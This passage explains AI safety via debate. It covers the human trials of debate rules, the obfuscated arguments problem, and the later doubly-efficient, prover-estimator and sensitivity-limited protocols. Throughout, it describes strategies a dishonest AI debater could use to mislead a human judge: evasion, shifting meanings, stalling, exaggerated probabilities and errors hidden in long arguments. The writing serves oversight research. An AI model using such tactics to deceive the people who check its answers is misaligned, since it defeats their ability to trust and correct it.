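In theory, the two methods can solve the same problems, those in the class PSPACE, when the debate has polynomial length and the tree of subquestions has polynomial depth.

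In practice, debate may need a much shallower tree than amplification. Suppose there are 1,024 holiday destinations and a person can compare only two at a time. Amplification could compare them in pairs, then compare the winners, and repeat until one is left, which takes ten levels. In debate, Alice names a destination and Bob names a better one if one exists, so two statements are enough. If both play perfectly, Alice has to name the best destination. The AI systems still have to search for it, but they do so before they speak.

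In debate, the defender can also look for a good way to split the question, so the person judging doesn't have to find one. For example, the usual proof that there are infinitely many primes shows how to construct a prime that isn't on a given finite list of primes. A judge can follow the argument once a defender suggests this step, but Harth points out that someone who didn't know the proof probably wouldn't think to ask about it. If only one of 10,000 possible explanations is simple enough and a person has time to consider 100 at random, they have a 1 per cent chance of finding it. In Harth's model, the defender can search all 10,000.

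Irving and colleagues say that amplification could gain the same advantage if developers trained the subquestion-writing model to expose errors in the assistant's answers. That would make amplification more like debate.

Every debate needs a ruling, so developers would have to train another model to imitate the judge, and *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* warns that this creates further difficulties. Irving and colleagues expect the imitation judge to need less ability than the debaters, because judging should be easier than debating. The imitation judge also has to stay accurate throughout training, as the debaters improve from beginners to systems that may be far more capable than any person.

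### Rules added after trials with people

In the second half of 2019, Barnes and colleagues tested debate with human debaters at OpenAI. One debater defended the right answer to a physics question, another defended a wrong one, and a judge who knew less than they did had to choose between the answers. One question was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The researchers aimed for judges to choose correctly more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes.

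At first, the debaters could write whatever they liked. Even capable, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate didn't reliably choose the right winner. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or changed the subject by asking new ones.

**Structured claims.** To stop this, Barnes and colleagues divided the debate into rounds, within which neither side can change the subject. In every round, each side supports its position with two to four short claims, then lists objections to the other side's argument. Each debater then accepts or challenges the objections they receive. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins the final round wins the debate.

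The rules also tell judges to assume that at least one debater is completely honest, so if both accept a claim, the judge can treat it as true. That assumption may be false in a real debate between AI systems. Barnes and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter as long as an honest debater beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time, because the best strategy is then to be honest. They also note that rewarding only complete honesty could make training harder, because a system that becomes slightly less dishonest may get no credit for it.

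**Whether the parts support the whole.** A dishonest debater could make only true claims that together gave a false impression. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes a further rule from 2020 that adds a question to every round, asking which side's main answer is better given all the answers in that round. An opponent can choose this question for the next round to examine. It serves the same purpose as the implication in Harth's model. In the two-hospital example, where every figure was correct, the opponent could use this question to argue that the hospitals treated different kinds of patients.

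The debaters also argue about which of two answers is better, rather than whether a claim is true. This avoids disputes over sentences such as "The King of France is bald", which philosophers disagree about because France has no king.

**Cross-examination.** Ambiguous words caused more trouble. In one debate, a debater argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg floating in a tub, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. The displacement doesn't increase if "the iceberg" means the ice and the air together. It does increase if the term means only the ice, but that doesn't make the water spill over. The debater could switch between the two meanings depending on which part the opponent challenged.

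Under the new rule, the system saves a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has no record of which part of the argument the debate examined next, so it can't choose the meaning that best suits that part. If copies consistently agree on a meaning, the opponent attacks whichever part of the argument that meaning makes false. If they disagree, the opponent can quote the contradiction to the judge. The questioning takes place outside the main debate, and the judge reads only the parts of it that a debater quotes.

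In the prime example, the dishonest debater said there are two primes "between 5 and 10". Under cross-examination, it says this means numbers greater than 5 and up to 10, which makes the claim false. Including 5 would have made the claim true, since 5 and 7 are both prime, but the debater had already counted 5 in the range up to 5, so the total would have been wrong.

With cross-examination, debaters of unlimited ability could settle any problem in NEXP instead of only those in PSPACE. A "yes" answer to a problem in NEXP has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time, so the proof may be exponentially long. The judge could never read such a proof, but a debater that must answer consistently about any part of it has in effect committed to all of it.

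Human debaters can't be copied, so Barnes and colleagues proposed substitutes for cross-examination in trials with people. For example, if an answer surprises the opponent, the debaters can return to the original statement, agree on what it meant and continue. This only works if both act in good faith, since a losing debater could keep going back forever. With AI systems, cross-examination might make training unstable, because a debater benefits from being unpredictable to its opponent but its answers must match those of its own copies. Barnes and colleagues think the resulting game may have no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side would want to change.

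**Giving up points to choose.** If a debater is chosen at random to pick the next subject, a dishonest debater can keep returning to the same question, and the debate may never reach anything the judge can decide. Barnes and Christiano therefore make debaters give up a small part of their score to choose. If neither is willing, the debate ends. If one is, that debater chooses, and if both are, one of them is picked at random. Stalling now lowers a debater's score, but a debater who expects to expose an error still has good reason to choose.

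**Scoring probabilities.** Debaters sometimes have to say how likely a claim is. Suppose the honest answer is 98 per cent and a dishonest debater says 99.99 per cent. If the better-looking answer simply wins, the dishonest debater wins 98 per cent of the time, whenever the claim turns out to be true. Barnes and Christiano instead use a scoring rule under which honest probabilities earn the highest average score. One such rule compares the logarithms of the probabilities that the debaters gave to what actually happened. With natural logarithms, the dishonest debater gains 0.02 points over the honest one when the claim is true and loses 5.3 when it is false:

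0.98 × 0.02 − 0.02 × 5.3 ≈ −0.09

A debater who exaggerates therefore loses about 0.09 points on average. This works only if training rewards the debaters' average score rather than how often they win.

As in Carlsmith's estimate, each probability assumes that the earlier claims are true. An honest debater who knows that claims A and B can't both be true, but not which is false, can then give A a probability of 50 per cent, and B a probability of zero if A is true. But in the same trials, dishonest debaters also built much larger arguments in which the honest side knew there was an error but couldn't find it. None of these rules solved that problem.

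## Arguments that both sides know are wrong but cannot fault

In a debate, the opponent has to find the false step in a bad argument. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often prevent this by making an argument so long, with so few false steps, that neither side knows where they are. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem. Both debaters may be sure that the conclusion is wrong, perhaps because a separate argument disproves it, but the honest debater still loses if it can't say which step to reject.

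Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that the best move in a debate may take too much computation to find. Barnes and Christiano added that people arguing in ordinary language could often create this situation, using arguments that looked much like honest ones.

### A number with no factor in sight

A computer can quickly show that a number is composite (not prime) without finding its factors. One simple test uses Pierre de Fermat's theorem that dividing 2^(n − 1) by an odd prime n leaves a remainder of 1. For n = 91 the remainder is 64, so 91 isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13. The Miller–Rabin test refines this test and works on numbers with hundreds of digits. Finding the factors of such a number can be far harder. RSA-2048, a 617-digit number set as a challenge to codebreakers, is the product of two large primes, and no published method can factor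 it on existing computers.

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 is prime. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a strategy in which the debater divides the possible factors into several ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. The ranges only have to cover numbers up to the square root, because every composite number has a prime factor at least that small. Exactly one of these claims is false. The honest debater knows this from a primality test but has to guess which range to challenge. If the guess is wrong, every later claim is true and the honest debater loses.

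An opponent that could always choose correctly could also factor the number. If the debaters halve the range each time, they reach a single candidate after about 1,024 rounds, and a computer can check it by division. An opponent that guesses in every round has about one chance in 2^1024 of ending on the factor.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice. The honest debater can give a fairly short proof that the test is reliable, and the dishonest one can only reply that the proof must contain an error. The judge might understand that an error in a short proof would be easy to find, while a factor of RSA-2048 would be hard to find. The judge can then count the dishonest debater's failure to find an error as good evidence for the proof, without counting the honest debater's failure to find a factor as evidence that the number is prime. The problem is more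 serious when the honest argument is also long and the judge can't tell which kind of error should be easy to find.

### What the judge sees

In the harder cases, a sound argument and an obfuscated one look almost the same to the judge.

| | The conclusion is true | The conclusion is false |
|---|---|---|
| What the defender says | An error is very unlikely | An error is very unlikely |
| What the opponent says | There is an error somewhere, but I can't find it | There is an error somewhere, but I can't find it |
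| What the judge finds on inspecting a step | It is correct | It is almost always correct |

No simple rule for the judge solves this. If the defender wins whenever the opponent fails to find an error, obfuscated arguments win. If the opponent can win just by claiming that an error exists, it can defeat any long argument, however sound. Declaring a draw doesn't help much either. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes said that she was as worried about dishonest debaters forcing draws as about them winning, because a method that usually ends in a draw is useless.

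When a single false step is enough to invalidate an argument, random checks will probably miss it unless the judge checks most of the steps, as with the tree of 4,096 leaves. An honest opponent who doesn't know which step is false can only say that each step is very likely to be right.

Debate was supposed to avoid the work of checking every branch of an argument by using the opponent's knowledge of where the error is. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), an opponent without that knowledge can do no better than guess at random. Developers could then get the same result from a program that picks branches at random.

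Even a large number of errors may not be enough for a debate to expose one. Barnes and colleagues point out that each random choice between two halves of an argument removes about half of the remaining errors from consideration. If 1,000 errors are spread over a million leaves, about one is left after ten rounds, with ten rounds still to go. The judge therefore reaches a false leaf in only about one in 1,000 debates.

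### The evidence from physics questions

The problem first came up in the trials of late 2019, when Barnes argued both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. She believed that without friction both jets must reach equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she argued that one jet would go farther, using the Bernoulli principle that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong, but she couldn't find the faulty step.

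A judge might prefer the perpetual motion argument because it is simpler. Barnes and colleagues didn't want to rely on this preference, because the judge would have to weigh two whole arguments against each other instead of ruling on one small claim.

For the trials with human debaters, the researchers took questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need careful thought but little mathematics. They looked for questions that debaters could answer reliably, judges often got wrong, and no single simple argument would settle. By 2020 they were also screening the judges, who were online workers. To qualify, a worker had to answer all five questions on critical reasoning correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. The researchers wanted judges who were careful but knew less physics than the debaters. A separate person, who didn't see the debate, answered the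 debaters' questions about what a problem meant.

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could make an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had studied. They published three examples, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string, as trees. At the early splits, it was unclear which half of the tree contained the mistake. They saw no easy way to find it without going through every claim.

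Barnes and Christiano also published parts of honest arguments for comparison, and these were long too. Trees with less than half of their branches filled in already had around 30 claims. The largest disagreement at any leaf was between probabilities of about 100 per cent and 96 per cent. A judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident to side with the honest debater, which they thought was probably too much to expect.

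Small disagreements at the leaves can add up to opposite conclusions. Suppose a conclusion depends on 60 leaves all being true. A debater who gives each leaf a probability of 100 per cent is certain of the conclusion. A debater who gives each leaf 96 per cent, and treats them as independent, thinks the conclusion is only about 9 per cent likely. A judge who sees only one leaf has to decide between the two debaters based on a difference of four percentage points.

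This evidence is suggestive but thin. Barnes told Filan that the researchers had "eyeballed" the arguments and had not robustly shown by experiment that the strategy works. A reader who asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws was told that nobody had tested this systematically. If people tried to write such arguments and failed, that wouldn't be very reassuring either, because AI systems trained on many debates might become much better at it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe obfuscation as a likely result of training in some settings, which goes beyond what the trials showed.

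It is also unclear how many subjects allow such arguments. In the comments on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post on the theory of debate, one reader notes that the chance of error has to be spread thinly over many leaves of the argument. This is easy with prime factors, but in other subjects a lie may soon contradict something else the debater has said. A reply suggests that weak forms are common, since anyone asked for the best of something may offer an answer that an opponent with more time can improve on. Factoring is unusual because a partial search normally finds nothing.

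### Which arguments can still be trusted

The PSPACE result gave hope that debate could check an argument far too large to write out, as long as a person could understand each step. Barnes and Christiano now consider that hope too optimistic. They say that if the debaters have only polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, a class that computer scientists believe is much smaller than PSPACE.

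MA is a class of problems named after Merlin and Arthur. Merlin, a wizard with unlimited computing power, writes a proof. Arthur has limited time to check it but can make random choices, and he must reach the right verdict with high probability. MA is like NP, the class of problems whose answers are quick to check, except that the check can use randomness. The proof can't be exponentially long, because Arthur wouldn't have time to read it.

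For debate, this means the debaters must be able to write out the whole argument. A model trained to imitate a human checker could then go through every step, so there would be little need for a complicated debate. The argument could still be much too long for a person to read, but it would have to be small compared with the computation used in training.

The comparison with MA isn't fully worked out. Barnes told Filan that the comparison is fairly simple when an argument needs every step. It is less clear when some steps are alternatives, so the conclusion can still hold if one of them fails.

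*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* shows how much efficiency debate could lose. Suppose an AI system solves a problem in 1,000 steps that only an AI can follow, and each step can be expanded into 1,000 steps that a person can judge. Writing everything out takes a million steps. In a recursive debate, the defender writes its own 1,000 steps, the opponent picks one, and the defender expands only that one, for a total of 2,000. But if the opponent can't tell which step is false, it has to ask for all of them to be expanded, and the total goes back to a million.

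Some long arguments are safe to check by sampling because they would fail only if they contained many errors. Li and colleagues give the example of a claim that needs the support of most of 99 papers. If the claim is false and a debater says that 66 papers support it, the debater must have misdescribed at least 17 of them. Checking ten of the 66 at random would catch at least one error about 96 per cent of the time. If the debater says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single misdescribed paper could change the result, and checking ten at random might have only a 20 per cent chance of finding it. Later debate rules use this difference.

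Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are short enough or robust enough. An expert can often be 90 per cent sure of something without being able to write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that would make a layperson equally sure. In their 2025 safety case, Buhl and colleagues still treat obfuscated arguments as the main reason a debate might reach a different result from examining the whole argument.

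### The same problem in amplification

Amplification has no dishonest opponent, but a person using it can still split a question into parts that the assistant can't answer. Suppose the person wants to know whether a large number is prime, and asks about 1,000 ranges separately, each time checking whether the number has a factor in that range. If only one range contains a factor, an assistant that always answers "no" is right 99.9 per cent of the time. The person combines the answers and wrongly concludes that the number is prime.

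Anyone who checked a sample of the assistant's answers would probably find nothing wrong. In the discussion of the 2020 report, the researchers said they can't always tell a tree like this from a good one without going through the whole tree. Barnes also told Filan that she expected developers to use something more like amplification than debate. She had studied debate partly because it needs only two debaters and a judge, while an experiment on a tree with 30 questions needs 30 people who haven't seen the rest of the tree.

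### Ways out that were discussed at the time

**Debating whether an argument is obfuscated.** One reader suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the other side's argument is obfuscated. This might work for RSA-2048, where the two arguments look very different. In physics, the honest debater's only reason for suspicion may be that it has solved many problems and found that this approach usually gets messy. Barnes gave the example of knowing from experience that a problem is easier to solve by tracking energy than by adding up forces. The dishonest debater can claim the opposite experience, and the judge can't quickly check either claim.

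An honest debater can't always avoid suspicion by explaining how it reached its answer, because it may have used shortcuts that the judge wouldn't accept. Replacing those shortcuts with steps a layperson can follow makes the argument longer and more like an obfuscated one.

Another reader proposed that each debater write out a full argument in terms the judge can understand before the debate starts. The other side could then quote any contradictory or unsupported passage. The researchers agreed that this works and said it was close to how they would run debates in practice. But it only covers arguments short enough to write out, so it stays within MA.

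**Relying on what a model has learned from data.** Barnes and Christiano also looked for ways to trust a model's learned knowledge without justifying it again in every debate. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* illustrates one proposal with dog breeds. Suppose every husky in a set of labelled photos is on snow, while some huskies in a second, unlabelled set are on grass. A model trained on the first set might learn to label any picture with a lot of white in it as a husky.

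Instead, the developers search for written instructions, z, that help people label the photos. They choose the instructions with the highest value of:

log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

P(z) is how plausible people find the instructions before seeing how well they work. The second part adds up how likely people think the correct label, yᵢ, is for each photo, xᵢ, when they follow the instructions. "A husky looks like a wolf" and "a husky is a picture with a lot of white" fit the first set equally well, but people find the wolf description far more plausible, so it scores higher. People then use it to label photos from the second set, and a model learns to imitate them.

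If this worked for physics, people could settle a debate about energy and forces by checking the instructions, without going back through all the training data. However, it may be impossible to put everything a model knows into usable instructions. Even for photos, the text could be enormous, and it is harder still to see how a person could follow instructions for predicting protein shapes. One alternative is to give people a neural network with notes on what each part detects, but the notes would have to be accurate and understandable.

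Barnes also told Filan that the instruction "copy the output of this large neural network" might fit the labelled data perfectly, but people who followed it would be back to trusting a system they can't check. The search has to favour instructions that people understand, even when these are harder to find. *Imitative Generalisation* calls the idea "more of a research proposal than an algorithm".

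## Debate rules that limit how a claim may be split

An obfuscated argument works because the defender chooses how to split the claim and the opponent has to find the false part. Since 2023, theorists have proposed debate rules that take away this advantage. Some make the defender write out the whole argument, and others penalise splits in which a small hidden error could flip the conclusion. In all of them, Alice defends an answer and Bob questions it.

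### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, leave Alice nowhere to hide an error:

1. Alice writes out every step that leads to her answer, in steps small enough for a person to judge.
2. Bob names one step that he thinks is wrong.
3. The judge rules on that step. If it is right, Alice wins. If not, Bob wins.

If Alice's answer is false, at least one step is wrong, and Bob can find it by going through the steps in order. The method is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the debaters and the judge. An honest debater needs only slightly more computation than solving the problem takes, and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge makes the same number of rulings however long the argument is.

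One use would be training an AI system to draft contracts. A misplaced comma in a contract can cost millions, so every passage matters, but paying lawyers to read a whole contract for each training example would cost far too much. Under these rules, the debaters, Alice and Bob, predict how a lawyer would judge each passage, and only the disputed passage goes to a real lawyer. After training, the debate still runs, but no person takes part, and users accept Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

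People often disagree, so another version of the rules uses probabilities. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because its method looks flawed. She has to state how likely a person is to agree that it is flawed, say 75 per cent. If Bob objects, several people rate the study, and Alice wins if about three-quarters of them call it flawed.

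If Bob doesn't object, the review has to continue with a single answer, so the debaters draw one at random. Each names a number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers, keep only the fractional part, and treat the study as flawed if the result is 0.75 or less. Neither debater can bias the draw if the other chooses at random.

Small errors in probabilities can add up. In an argument of 1,000 steps, changing each probability by a tenth of a percentage point might be enough to change the conclusion. The theorem therefore uses a number, K, to limit this effect. If no probability changes by more than some amount, the probability of the conclusion changes by less than K times that amount. The number of human ratings required grows with K². Because the constants in the proof are also very large, the published rules require about 20 million ratings of the disputed step even with K = 1, so a practical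 version would have to use a much rougher estimate.

The main drawback of these rules is that Alice must be able to write out the complete argument in steps a person could judge. This may be impossible when her answer rests on patterns learned from a huge amount of data, and even when it is possible, the argument may be far too long. Recursive debate was meant to avoid writing everything out, so these rules remove its main advantage.

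### Making the defender find the error

Brown-Cohen and colleagues returned to recursive splitting in 2025 with prover-estimator debate. Alice, the prover, still splits the claim, but Bob, the estimator, only gives probabilities and never has to say which part is false.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives the probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's figure is too high, too low or about right.
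3. Alice splits the claim into subclaims, and Bob gives a probability for each. These can depend on whether the earlier subclaims are true.
4. The combining rule turns Bob's new figures into a probability for the claim. If this differs from his earlier figure in the direction Alice named, she gains points. If it differs in the other direction, she loses points.
5. Alice picks a subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2.
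6. At the last level, the judge rules on the remaining claim. Alice gains or loses points depending on how the ruling compares with Bob's figure.

Suppose Bob gives a claim a probability of 90 per cent and Alice says this is too high. If his probabilities for the subclaims imply only 60 per cent, she gains an average of 0.3 points, multiplied by a weight for that round, and Bob loses the same amount. If she had said "too low", she would have lost that amount and Bob would have gained it. "About right" would have scored zero for both.

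Suppose Alice splits a false claim into 100 subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. For example, each subclaim might be that a large number has no factors in a particular range. In ordinary recursive debate, Bob would have to guess which subclaim is false, with a 1 per cent chance of being right. Here he can instead say that the original claim is almost certainly false and that each subclaim has a 99 per cent chance of being true. These figures are consistent because he expects exactly one subclaim to be false.

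Alice has to find a subclaim that Bob has misjudged, but she doesn't know where the error is either. She will probably pick a true subclaim, for which his 99 per cent is only one point too low. If she hides another error in the same way at the next level, his figure will be off by about a hundredth of a point. Her score depends on how far off he is, so she gains almost nothing from a flaw she can't find.

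Alice can also earn a small reward at the start if her answer matches a random "yes" or "no" drawn using Bob's first probability. If Bob's probabilities follow the truth, she earns this reward most often by answering correctly.

The proof shows that for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who needs only moderately more computation and whose figures she can't, on average, tell apart from the truth. It constructs this Bob by repeatedly adjusting his figures to remove any pattern that would let Alice predict the direction of his errors. Each adjustment requires the true answers, so nobody could actually run this procedure, and training would have to find such a Bob another way. Guan and Hou have since trained language models under these rules in *When Debate Fails*.

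### Stability

A dishonest Bob can use the same figures against a true claim. Suppose Alice splits a true claim into 100 subclaims, all true and all necessary. Bob says the claim is false and gives each subclaim a 99 per cent chance of being true. Alice knows that every figure is too low, but only by one percentage point. She therefore earns about as few points as a dishonest Alice who had hidden an error, so the two cases can't be told apart by the score.

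To win, an honest Alice needs a stable decomposition, one whose conclusion doesn't turn on small errors in the subclaims. Let pᵢ be the correct probability of subclaim i and qᵢ any other estimate of it. The main theorem requires that, for some small amount ε:

if |pᵢ − qᵢ| < ε for every i, then |P(claim, using p) − P(claim, using q)| < ε/2

Suppose ε is 10 percentage points and every subclaim is true. If Bob gives each subclaim a probability above 90 per cent, he must give the claim a probability above 95 per cent. If he gives the claim 95 per cent or less, either his probabilities are inconsistent or he is off by at least 10 points on some subclaim. Alice can point out the inconsistency or follow the error down to the next level, and the judge eventually rules on it.

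Alice may have lost points to Bob in earlier rounds, so the rules give later rounds more weight. With ε at 10 points, each round has 80 times the weight of the one before. Alice then gains more when Bob's error is exposed than she lost in all the earlier rounds.

The rule that a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it can be stable or unstable, depending on how many papers support the claim. Suppose 66 papers do, but Bob is only 90 per cent sure of each one, and he is certain that the other 33 don't. If he treats the papers as independent, the chance that a majority support the claim is about 99.98 per cent. If only 50 papers support it and he has the same doubts about each, the chance falls to about 0.5 per cent. Scientists who combine the results of many studies run a similar check when they leave out one study at a time to see whether the conclusion changes.

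Theorists want debate rules to be complete, meaning that a debater defending a true claim can win, and sound, meaning that a debater defending a false claim can be beaten. Prover-estimator debate needs stability only for completeness, because an honest Bob can still beat a false claim that Alice has split in an unstable way. A lack of stability makes the method less useful because some true claims lose, but it doesn't help false claims win.

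This requires more computation from Bob. The proof's upper limit on that computation includes a factor of 2^(2q), where q is the number of subclaims at each split, because his figures have to cover every combination of true and false subclaims. This factor is about a million for 10 subclaims, a trillion for 20, and 4 × 10^59 for the 99 papers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether Bob needs that much computation.

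Developers would also have to run many debates before the rewards became informative. The number of debates needed grows in proportion to the length of the question, n, whereas checking the whole argument takes about n^c steps for some constant c. If n is 1,000 and c is 2, that means about 1,000 debates, compared with about a million steps to check the whole argument, ignoring constant factors.

### Rejecting delicate splits

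In 2026, Li and colleagues published simpler rules for the same class of problems. Everyone agrees in advance on the combining rule, the number of levels (d), and a limit on how sensitive each split may be to errors.

1. Alice answers the question yes or no.
2. She splits it into subquestions and answers each of them. If the combining rule doesn't turn these answers into her original one, she loses.
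3. Bob calculates how sensitive the result is to errors in her answers. If it exceeds the limit, she loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks a subquestion at random, using probabilities from the same calculation. The debate returns to step 2 with that subquestion.
5. After d splits, the judge answers the remaining question. Alice wins if her answer matches.

Bob doesn't need to know which of Alice's answers are wrong. He only has to understand how they combine.

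He measures sensitivity by fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. A sensitive block is a set of Alice's answers that would change the conclusion if they were all wrong. In the earlier example, if she says that 66 of the 99 papers support a false claim, she must have misreported at least 17 of them. Any 17 of those 66 answers form a sensitive block, and no smaller set does.

To find ρ, Bob gives each sensitive block B a weight, w_B, and makes the total as large as possible:

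ρ = max Σ w_B, over all sensitive blocks B

with w_B ≥ 0 for every block, and Σ w_B ≤ 1 for each answer i, where the second sum covers only the blocks that contain i

This is a linear program, which maximises or minimises a sum within limits that are also sums. Here it measures how thinly Alice can spread her lies across her answers. If she picks a block to lie about at random, with probability proportional to these weights, each answer has at most a 1/ρ chance of being a lie.

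Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, and here both give the same value. In the dual, Bob gives each answer i a weight, tᵢ, and makes the total as small as possible:

ρ = min Σ tᵢ, over all answers i

with tᵢ ≥ 0 for every answer, and Σ tᵢ ≥ 1 over the answers in each sensitive block

Bob's search strategy comes from the dual. He picks answer i with probability equal to its weight tᵢ divided by the sum of all the weights. The weights in any sensitive block add up to at least 1, so whichever block Alice lied about, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking an answer from it.

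Bob can give each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 a weight of zero. Any block then has a total weight of at least 1, and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. In practice he picks one of the 66 at random. The table shows how ρ changes with the rule and with what Alice says.

| Combining rule | Papers Alice says support the claim | Fewest she must have misreported if it is false | ρ | Minimum chance that Bob picks a false answer |
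|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the 99 must support it | 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Most of the 99 must support it | 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| Most of the 99 must support it | 80 | 31 | 2.6 | 39% |
| Most of the 99 must support it | 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |
| All 99 must support it | 99 | 1 | 99 | 1% |

When any one of several reasons would be enough to make a claim true, ρ depends on Alice's answer. If she says that at least one reason holds, ρ is only 1, because Bob can check a reason she accepts. If she says that none holds, ρ equals the number of reasons, because an error about any one of them could overturn her answer. This makes a claim such as "no holiday destination is better than Alaska" hard to defend under these rules.

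Alice can't avoid the limit by splitting more gradually. If a conclusion needs 64 subclaims, she could pair them up so that each split has only two parts and ρ is 2. But this takes six levels of splitting, and 2^6 is still 64.

### Why a false claim gets caught

Let ρ now stand for the agreed limit. Li and colleagues prove that whenever Alice's original answer is false, she loses with a probability of at least:

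1/ρ^d

The proof traces a wrong answer down the tree of subquestions. If Alice's answer to the current question is wrong but her split has passed both checks, at least one of her answers to the subquestions must also be wrong, because correct answers to all of them would have produced the correct conclusion.

Correcting all her wrong answers at this split would change the conclusion, so they form a sensitive block. Their weights add up to at least 1, and the weights of all the answers add up to at most ρ. Bob therefore picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ, in which case the next level also starts from a wrong answer.

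The same reasoning applies at each level, so after d levels Alice loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d, either because she failed a check or because she reached the judge with a wrong answer.

Suppose the limit is 4 and there are three levels: 99 papers, 99 questions about each paper, and 99 details behind each question. A single run catches a false claim at least one time in 64, so about 190 runs catch it with 95 per cent probability. The judge rules on at most one leaf per run, or about 190 of the 970,299 (99³) leaves in the full tree.

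With a limit of 50, the same confidence would take about 374,000 runs. If every answer had to be right (ρ = 99), it would take 2.9 million, about three times the number of leaves, because random checks often land on the same leaf again.

An honest Alice never loses if she can find a split within the limit at every level, answer every subquestion correctly and predict the judge's rulings. The last condition matters over many runs. If the judge ruled against 1 per cent of correct leaves at random, Alice would get through 190 runs without a loss only about 15 per cent of the time. Using several judges for each leaf would help. A Bob who could predict their rulings would also help, since he could check most leaves himself and show the judges only those where Alice seems to be wrong.

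### Why other rules can't do much better

Li and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the work involved, even for a checker that can see the whole tree, question Alice, get help from an honest Bob, and choose each leaf after reading the previous ones. They assume that each leaf is a different question and that the sensitivity is at least ρ at every split.

Even then, a liar can spread the errors so thinly that a checker who reads m leaves has at most an m/ρ^d chance of finding one. To reach the right verdict with probability 1 − δ, whether the claim is true or false, the checker must read at least this many:

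m ≥ (1 − 2δ) × ρ^d

With ρ = 4, three levels and 95 per cent reliability, the minimum is 58 leaves. The new rules use about 190, so no other rules could be much more than three times as efficient in this case.

This limit counts the leaves Bob reads as well as those that go to the judge. It therefore doesn't conflict with Brown-Cohen and colleagues' finding that a judge may have to read only a few bits of a debate. Their debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob already knows where the error is.

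The lower limit applies if researchers can learn about human judgement only by asking a person yes-or-no questions. Computer scientists call such a source a black box because nobody can inspect how it produces its answers. To check delicate arguments with less work, researchers would need another source of information.

In other settings, access to a test's internal workings helps a great deal. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a single untrusted party with unlimited computing power can convince a fast checker of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, with no opponent. The method rewrites the checker's test as a polynomial and evaluates it at numbers other than 0 and 1. Human judgement doesn't come as a formula that can be rewritten this way, and Li and colleagues think it implausible that these methods could be adapted to it. They leave open whether other information about human judgement would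 help, or whether Bob could use his ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) look for ways to check a single AI system without an opponent. They doubt that developers can count on having two equally able debaters, one of whom is truthful. Their methods work in two special cases.

Under one rule, the conclusion must still hold if a small share of the human judgements are wrong. Suppose an argument uses 10,000 judgements and its conclusion holds unless more than 5 per cent of them are wrong. If the conclusion is false, 59 random checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding an error. In the full method, the system also commits to a summary of its record at the start, so that it can't change its answers once it learns which ones will be checked.

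Li and colleagues point out that any argument this robust also has a low ρ. Their rules allow Bob to check some answers more often than others, and let Alice choose each split during the debate. The rules from Chen and colleagues require a description of the whole computation in advance.

In the other case, the answers come from a source with a known algebraic structure, such as a database rewritten as a polynomial. The checker then needs only one query, even for a delicate argument. The lower limit doesn't apply here because the checker knows more than a list of yes-or-no answers. However, the guarantee holds only against a system with limited computing power, and nobody has shown that human judgement has such a structure.

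### How the guarantees compare

| | Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | Prover-estimator debate (2025) | Debate with a sensitivity limit (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an honest Alice needs | The whole argument in steps a person can judge | A stable split at each level | A split within the limit at each level |
| What Bob does | Names a wrong step | Gives probabilities | Calculates ρ and picks at random |
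| Where the guarantee holds | On every question | On average over many questions | On every question |
| Does Bob's winning strategy depend on Alice's? | No | Yes | No |
| Main price | Writing everything out | Bob's computation and many debates | About ρ^d runs |

Prover-estimator debate guarantees accuracy only on average. If training works as the theorem assumes, Alice is right on more than 1 − 4ε of the questions, which is 96 per cent when ε is 0.01. Her errors could still include the questions that matter most. By contrast, under the 2026 rules, repeated runs will probably catch a false answer to any individual question.

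The guarantees also differ in what Bob has to know about Alice. Prover-estimator debate relies on a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. For every dishonest Alice there is a Bob who can beat her, but the Bob required may depend on her strategy. Both systems keep changing during training, so a Bob that has learned to counter one kind of dishonesty might fail against the next.

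Under the 2026 rules, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other side does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. Bob could even be an ordinary program if the combining rule is simple, but an irregular rule could make his calculation much harder, since 99 answers can form more than 10^29 blocks.

### Sound arguments that the rules reject

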